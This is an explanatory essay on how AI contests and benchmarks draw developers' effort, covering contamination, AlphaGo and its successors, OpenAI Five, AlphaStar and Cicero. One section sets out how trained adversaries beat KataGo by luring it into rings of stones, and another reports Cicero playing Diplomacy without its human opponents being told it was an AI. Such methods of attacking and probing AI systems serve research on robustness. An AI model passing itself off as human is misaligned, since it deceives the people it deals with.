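# Contests, prizes and prestige milestones in AI: how they draw developers' effort and what the wins show

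## Public targets for AI, and how to tell a broad gain from a narrow one

AI developers have repeatedly aimed for targets that the public can recognise. Teams have built systems to beat champions at the board game Go, to win a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and to earn gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. A system that wins a famous contest may have become better at a whole field, only at that contest, or some of each.

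The announcement of a win rarely settles whether the gain is broad or narrow. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote in July 2025 that the company had reached gold-medal level without "narrow, task-specific methodology". A few weeks later, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the medals gave little information about progress because the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Both statements can be true, since Wei was describing how OpenAI built the system and Epoch AI was judging how much anyone could infer from its score.

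### Milestones, prizes and benchmarks

A prestige milestone is a publicly recognised feat, such as olympiad gold, that rewards the developer mainly with reputation. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor offers in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal. In 2023, for example, the trading firm XTX Markets created the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund with a $5 million grand prize for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) distinguishes inducement prizes from recognition prizes such as the Nobels, which reward past work and have no specific technical goal.

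A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Developers can usually run it on their own models whenever they like. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

These categories overlap. The grand prize just mentioned pays for a prestige milestone, and the ARC Prize attaches money to a benchmark. Even with cash prizes, some experts consider recognition and publicity sometimes more important than the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*. For interpreting a score, the category matters less than whether the questions are new. The IMO sets new problems every year, whereas a benchmark's questions can be publicly available online for years.

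### How developers train a model and prepare it for a contest

A general-purpose model is trained to handle many kinds of task, and today is usually a large language model. A specialised system is built for one kind of task, such as Go or geometry proofs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text and other material through the model, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal settings until it captures the patterns in that material. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs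 more likely. In mathematics, for example, the model can write many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training procedure makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. A proof has no single final answer to compare, so some developers have their systems write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

Performance also depends on what happens after training. Test-time compute is the computation used while a model answers a question. With more of it, a model can write out longer reasoning or make several attempts. A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that organises its attempts, memory, tools or checking. Epoch AI concludes in its notes on SWE-bench Verified that performance on that benchmark depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities.

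A developer preparing for a contest can intervene at each of these points. It can add past papers to the training data, run reinforcement learning on contest-style problems, write instructions full of hints, build a scaffold to suit the format, or assign good people to the work for several months. Any such effort directed at one contest is contest-specific preparation.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. When OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2 and two rival models, all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or of the human-written fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do so. *Benchleaking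 Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models for leaked test questions by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last.

### Five checks

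Five questions help to separate a broad gain from a narrow one:

1. What preparation did the developer aim at the contest?
2. Does the result survive without that preparation?
3. How does the system do on fresh tasks in the same domain that nobody targeted?
4. How much computation did the result take, and how many attempts?
5. Did the ability appear later in general models or in useful work?

Developers can prepare a model for a test without cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on the test questions themselves. This includes adding question-and-answer examples to pre-training and choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard such preparation as acceptable, or at least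 unavoidable, but two models with the same score may have had very different amounts of it.

A known format encourages developers to prepare for a particular contest. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an exam for language models in which the organisers would keep even the types of task secret until every entrant had committed to a final model. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) keeps its problems secret until the day, but anyone can study decades of past papers to see what sort of problem to expect. An olympiad can therefore reward years of olympiad preparation even when it is a blind test, meaning that nobody preparing a system could have seen the answers.

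Running the same system without the preparation would directly show what the preparation contributed, but often only the developer can do that. Outsiders can instead give every model the same preparation and see whether the leader still leads. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models. Among models pre-trained with equal computation, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, the gap on each test was about half a point.

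The practice material for mathematics held some 600,000 examples, which presumably teach some mathematics as well as the style of the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a leaner experiment that partly addresses this concern. Wang and Heckel gave each model a single problem with its answer, then used reinforcement learning on the test questions without the answers, rewarding a model whenever it agreed with its own most common answer. Models that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematics had led their shared base model by 27 points on average, and nearly all of that lead disappeared after this training. A model that had learned from the outputs of a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Both experiments used small models by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading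 ones, but a lead of 20 points or more can evidently be mostly familiarity with the test.

Fresh tasks test transfer, which is improvement on tasks that a model was not specifically trained or prepared for. Even a small change to the old tasks can reveal a shortfall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a rerun of 89 coding tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of each model's original score was therefore specific to the original tasks, though both models still solved well over half of the altered ones.

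A high benchmark score can reflect a skill specific to that benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, found that many top-scoring models tend to reproduce a benchmark's own transcript even where the audio differs from it. This tendency often weakened with newly recorded speakers from the same kind of source. In programming, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B beats an older coding model on SWE-bench but does substantially worse at completing code. It also found that among leading systems, the stronger models tend to do better on most tasks. A benchmark score is a poorer guide to broader ability when two models are close, or when one of them has had special training for the task.

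A new test also has to be sound. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that could reject correct solutions, and others had tests that incomplete work could pass. If the estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks has passed some of the broken ones.

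The amount of computation and the number of attempts matter because repetition alone can raise a score. If a system has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. To benefit from this, it needs a way to pick out the good attempt, which a formal proof checker provides and a model grading its own work provides less reliably. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* likens the practice to several students working separately and then handing in only the best solution. A developer can also test many models privately and announce only one. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tried up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing the best scorer. Wins achieved in these ways are still real, but a solution that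 took a great deal of computation is weak evidence of what the same model will do for an ordinary user on a single try.

The slowest thing to learn, and probably the most important, is whether the ability later appeared in general models or useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness in practice. If general models can do the same thing two years later, the contest work may have led to that ability, or general progress may have produced it independently.

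### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. One developer prepares hard for a contest, and a rival ignores it. Before and after this preparation, both take the contest and a second test from the same domain that neither has targeted.

| | Contest score | Untargeted test score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that prepared | 30 → 80 | 30 → 50 |
| Rival that ignored the contest | 30 → 45 | 30 → 45 |

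The developer's contest score has risen by 50 points. The rival gained 15 without trying for the contest, so 15 points can count as general progress that every developer was making anyway. On the untargeted test, the developer gained 20 points, 5 more than the rival. Those 5 points are a wider benefit, and the natural guess is that they are transfer from the contest work. The remaining 30 points appear only in the contest, so a headline about the 50-point gain would mostly describe improvement limited to the contest.

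The calculation assumes that the two tests are equally difficult and that a point on one is worth a point on the other. The rival's equal scores on the two tests support this, but only for scores between 30 and 45. If half the questions on the untargeted test were too hard for any existing system, the developer could not have scored above 50 on it, however broad its gain, and the 30 points would be an artefact of that limit.

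Schools have the same problem. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2009) compared results on American states' high-stakes exams with results on a low-stakes national test. It found considerable "test score inflation", meaning that scores rose faster on the state exams. But Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that such gaps may come partly from differences in what the tests measure, as well as from teaching to the test. In the invented case, some of the 30 points could likewise be real skill that the contest tests and the other test does not.

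The sum also assumes that the rival did not prepare and that the two developers would otherwise have improved at the same rate. But training on test-like tasks has been common since late 2023, so the rival may have prepared, and the developer's extra 5 points might have come from a larger model that had nothing to do with the contest. If 5 of the rival's 15 points came from undisclosed preparation that helped it equally on both tests, general progress is 10 points and the wider benefit is also 10. The 30 stays the same because it depends only on the developer's own two scores.

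## AlphaGo and the game of Go

DeepMind, a London company that Google acquired in 2014, built AlphaGo to play a single board game, Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's top professionals, by four games to one. DeepMind published a detailed account of an early version, then built successors that each worked without something AlphaGo had needed. These successors help show how much of the achievement was specific to Go.

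### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but before 2015 the best Go programs had only reached the level of good amateurs. According to Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, some researchers had claimed that computers would never defeat the top human players.

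Go was hard for computers partly because it has so many possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game for Go, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences in Go, and 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, in chess.

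Computers mastered chess before Go partly because chess positions are easier to score. No computer can search chess or Go to the end, so chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position with a formula that counts such things as the pieces each side has left. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, where all the stones are alike and a group's survival can depend on fights that have not started yet. Go programmers therefore turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. This got their programs to strong amateur level.

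### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind began with a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an online server. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy that was right only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so it could quickly play a game through to the end.

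The next stage, reinforcement learning, trained a copy of the policy network to win games rather than predict human moves. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. After about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only imitated humans.

The third component, a value network, estimates who will win from a given position, as the formula does in chess. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

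During a match, AlphaGo used all this in a tree search. It ran many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and the search has tried it seven times. Its bonus is proportional to 0.4 / (1 + 7), or 0.05. On the same scale, an untried move given 10% has a bonus of 0.10, so the search will try it next unless the first move's results are clearly better. At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played by the crude policy, and used that average to update Q for every move along the line. When the search ended,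 AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo's search took its candidate moves from a network trained to imitate human players. This worked better than using the network trained further by self-play, even though that network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play instead improved AlphaGo through its value network, which estimated the likely winner from a given position.

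### The two matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, so the published score is fair, but the combined score of 8–2 better shows how far ahead the program was.

For that match AlphaGo ran on many machines with a total of 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). A single-machine version with 48 processors and 8 GPUs lost 77% of its games against the larger one but won 494 of 495 against other Go programs, so the advance over earlier programs did not depend on the extra hardware. Training the three networks on 50 GPUs took three weeks, one day and one week respectively, or about 1,450 GPU-days in total, not counting experiments or the generation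 of self-play positions. The paper has 20 authors.

DeepMind improved both networks and the search before the match against Lee in Seoul. In *8 years later*, a recollection for Google's blog, Lee admits he expected an easy victory. He won only the fourth game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), puts the match's audience at more than 200 million.

The best-known moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that almost all the commentators said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. The search rule allows for such moves because a tiny P only makes the search slow to try a move. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. The program could therefore go beyond the human games it had learned from.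 Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, nonetheless says AlphaGo was made of "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students in the course.

### What the successors did without

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random play, with a single network that both proposed moves and estimated the winner. DeepMind also made the search part of the training. In each self-play game, the search improved on the network's first choice of move, and training then adjusted the network towards the improved choice and the actual result. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the older version.

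AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Hassabis writes that it mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, looked ahead using its own learned model of what would follow from each move, without being given the rules. This let it play Atari video games too.

| System | Human games in training | Rules supplied for search | Games |
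|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |

The last column describes what the method could learn when trained on one game at a time. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. The original AlphaGo was narrower still, because its value network had learned only from games in which White received 7.5 extra points for moving second. To test AlphaGo in handicap games, where the weaker side gets extra stones at the start, DeepMind had to use non-standard rules that kept the bonus at 7.5.

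AlphaGo itself did not transfer to other problems, but its method of combining a network's suggestions with search, and learning from the results, transferred well to problems that, like Go, have fixed rules and a clear result. These features let a computer play millions of games of Go and score each one without human help. Formal proofs can also be scored automatically, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's later system for writing them, reuses AlphaZero's method.

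Hassabis traces AlphaGo's influence further, through the protein-structure system AlphaFold to DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini models. Some of those links are weaker. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from known protein structures, without self-play or a search over moves, so it probably drew on the confidence and experience gained from AlphaGo more than on the method. Hassabis also calls Gemini's approach to olympiad mathematics "inspired by AlphaGo", which is too vague for an outsider to check.

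Professional Go players now study with KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In a July 2026 lecture, Lee argued that studying with AI had widened the gap between players because the best ones make better use of it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

### How weak opponents beat superhuman programs

There was reason to expect that a program trained by self-play would have few weaknesses. In every game it faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, and mathematicians can prove that idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy nobody can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

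The researchers trained an opponent, or adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of the program, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. A simple patch completely stopped this attack. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

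The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games when the patched KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, when a single move can take over an hour on good home hardware.

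The adversary plays badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

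To fix this, KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won 0 of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version running with more search, still by capturing rings of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program:

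- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's version of May 2024 had over twice as much of this training as the version that Wang and colleagues had beaten. It lost 56% of games while examining 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary, which used no ring at all, won 91% against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.
- **Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence.** The final program lost 42% of games to the final adversary at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.
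- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements and may seldom reach the positions that would expose them.

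DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not run the attack on it. But people have used ring captures to beat several other leading programs, and Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used a moderate amount of search. AlphaGo probably had similar weaknesses.

AlphaGo's win over Lee still stands. The adversary could practise against a frozen copy of its opponent for as long as the researchers' computers allowed, whereas Lee had only five games. Almost any fixed strategy in a game this complex will have a flaw. The ring is striking because people can easily learn to defend against it, while a far stronger program kept losing to new variations.

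Matches against professionals test a program only in the positions that professionals reach, and professionals had no reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs. A rating based on such matches also assumes that whoever beats a stronger player would beat a weaker one. But the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's normal play is superhuman, but that does not mean it plays at least as well as a human in every position.

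The size of KataGo's lead depends heavily on how its opponent plays. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin began with two stones on the board to offset the program's superiority, and won the second game with a strategy that had taken more than a month to prepare (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*). He lost the first game but won the match 2–1 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). The expert on Wang's team had beaten an older version of KataGo by playing for the ring, even after giving it a head start of nine stones.

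## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Go players see the whole board, take turns and face a single opponent. After AlphaGo, developers turned to games that lack some of these features. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a video game of war between two players. Meta built Cicero for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate with one another. All three systems beat strong human players, but the conditions of play affect how much we can conclude from the wins.

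### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, each player controls one "hero", a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the other team's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five chose an action roughly 20,000 times, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The benefit of a good decision may therefore appear only thousands of steps later.

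*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system without human games. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Because the final result comes so late, the team used its knowledge of the game to add intermediate signals to the reward, such as collecting resources and heroes dying. It trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the network.

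Training was on a new scale, running from June 2018 to April 2019 and using up to 1,536 GPUs just to update the network. OpenAI (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play. By its match against the world champions, the system had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10²² operations (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). This figure covers only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on playing the games.

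During those ten months, the game's publisher kept changing Dota 2 and OpenAI kept changing the network. Restarting training each time would have taken too much computation, so the team developed a way to carry learned settings over into an altered network. It called this "surgery" and used it more than 20 times. Afterwards the team trained a new player from scratch in the final set-up, which took two months and about a fifth of the original computation. The new player won over 98% of games against the old one. Much of the original computation had evidently gone on working out how to train the system.

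OpenAI also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use certain items that let one player control several units. Scripts written by the team decided which items to buy. The network received data directly from the game, so it saw everything visible to its team at once, whereas a person has to click around the map. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, a little faster than the typical human time of about 250.

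The choice of heroes mattered a lot. OpenAI reported that in early August 2018 the system won a best-of-three match against a team with four members who had played professionally. It lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost two games to stronger players at the game's world championship, where a third party chose the line-ups, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). OpenAI then spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The system reached about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes, but it was not improving fast enough to play them at professional level in time, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool.

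On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributes the turnaround since August to eight times as much training computation. Two games are too few to show whether people could find a weakness, so OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Without those games, its win rate was still about 99.0%.

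Only 29 of the 3,193 human teams won a game. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team accounted for 10 of the 42 human wins, and three others each won three in a row. Those teams may have found a repeatable way to win. But players had only four days to look for one, and nobody had the chance to train an adversary against a frozen copy of the bot, as Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo.

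### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. As in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all the others. A program that only plays itself can therefore go in circles without getting any stronger, learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again.

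DeepMind started from human play, as it had with AlphaGo. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. They also gave it a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so that it would learn many styles of play. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for straying too far from human play. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while an agent that learned without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent.

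The reinforcement learning took place in a "league" of 12 agents and their frozen earlier versions. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" played to beat the main agents, exposing weaknesses that the main agents could then correct. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter.

For about half of a main agent's games, the chance of facing a given opponent was proportional to

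(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. If p is 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, which makes about 17,000 chip-days.

The public first learned of AlphaStar through an earlier version with fewer restrictions. In December 2018 that version played five private games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. Scientific American reported that critics considered the contest unfair because of the program's superhuman speed and precision.

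In its January announcement of the wins, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days later it clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

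Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked when the fast bursts happened. In one game, MaNa's peak came early, while he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar's came in battle. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second stretch of combat at almost 500 actions per minute or more. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and one had won a game with a peak of 215. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* reports another analysis that put some of AlphaStar's bursts above 1,000, so the size of the advantage depends on how actions are counted. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, thinks speed probably decided the matches, and the averages that DeepMind first published cannot rule this out.

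This version of AlphaStar also received a list of every visible unit on the map, whereas people see one screenful at a time and have to move the camera. In January 2019 MaNa played a live game against a prototype that had to move a camera, and won by exploiting its poor handling of its units. The camera restriction may not explain the loss, because the prototype had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa notes that agents with that much training lost 94% of their league games against the agents that had beaten MaNa.

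DeepMind then made the conditions stricter. The final AlphaStar used a camera view, played all three races and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements. TLO, by then a co-author of the research, judged the conditions fair. The game can count one of these actions as up to three, so the limit is hard to compare with the earlier figures. But Korzekwa watched replays of games that players believed were against AlphaStar that summer, and saw peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, all outside combat.

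This version played 30 games as each race, anonymously, on the game's official server. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with every race. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. To check their calculation, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated TLO's rating from 200 recent matches, which came to 6,334. By their formula, even the Protoss agent would win only about 46% of games against a player with that rating. AlphaStar was clearly very good under the stricter limits, but not as good as its ten straight wins had made it look.

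The anonymous games were also a poor test for weaknesses, because opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts blocking themselves into their own bases with buildings and sticking to failing tactics. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), MaNa is quoted as saying he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

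### Cicero

Diplomacy players control the great powers of Europe just before the First World War and compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Before each turn they talk privately in pairs, then everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit often needs another player's support to advance, but no promise is binding.

Self-play is less reliable in a game like Diplomacy, where players need allies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it may settle on conventions that work between copies of a program but make no sense to people. Meta therefore kept Cicero close to human play.

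Cicero's messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model that only imitates such messages may write plausible ones that serve no plan. To connect the model's messages to Cicero's moves, the team labelled each training message with an "intent", meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. During a game, a separate planning module supplied the intents. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model would write a message asking Italy for support. Experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan when the model had an intent, and 83% when it had only the conversation and the state of the game.

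The planner had to predict what the other players would do. It assumed that each of them wanted to do well but also tended to play as people usually do. In simplified form, each player seeks a high value of

U = u − λD.

Here u is how well the player can expect to do, D measures how far the player departs from typical human behaviour, and λ is the weight on that departure. The predicted probability of a move is therefore proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where τ is how often people would choose the move in that position after that conversation, and Q is how good the move is. Suppose people choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and Q is one unit higher for the bold move. The predicted probability of the bold move is then 40% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 0.2.

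A promise raises τ for the promised move, but Q can still lead the planner to expect a betrayal. For its own orders, Cicero used a λ of only 0.003, so it could depart from human habits when another move looked better. It replanned each time it sent or received a message. Filters then removed many of the messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have helped an opponent.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Nobody had told the players that they were facing an AI, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed. Short negotiations probably helped Cicero go unnoticed, since its occasional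 mistakes had less time to arouse suspicion. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest longer formats as a harder test. They also note that Cicero considered how a conversation would affect the current turn's moves, but not how it would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated how much Cicero's success depended on its conversation. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games the three used their full language abilities, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The copies limited to messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added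 2.8 centres. Conversation therefore made no detectable difference in games between copies of Cicero, although copies that already plan alike may gain less from talking than people do.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres, on average, than people playing the same power, and this was true for all seven powers. As Austria, for example, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0.

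Cicero was much less persuasive than human players. The researchers asked players to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient then adopted a suggested move that had not been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of attempts with other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Cicero also seemed to break promises less often than people did, but only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real.

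These players knew that an AI was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents it was playing. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. By their own account, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. Distrust of a machine may therefore explain some of Cicero's difficulty in persuading people. Cicero still kept winning without much success at persuasion, which suggests that its main strength was tactics. Neither experiment put a silent Cicero among people who could talk, which would show more directly how much its messages helped.

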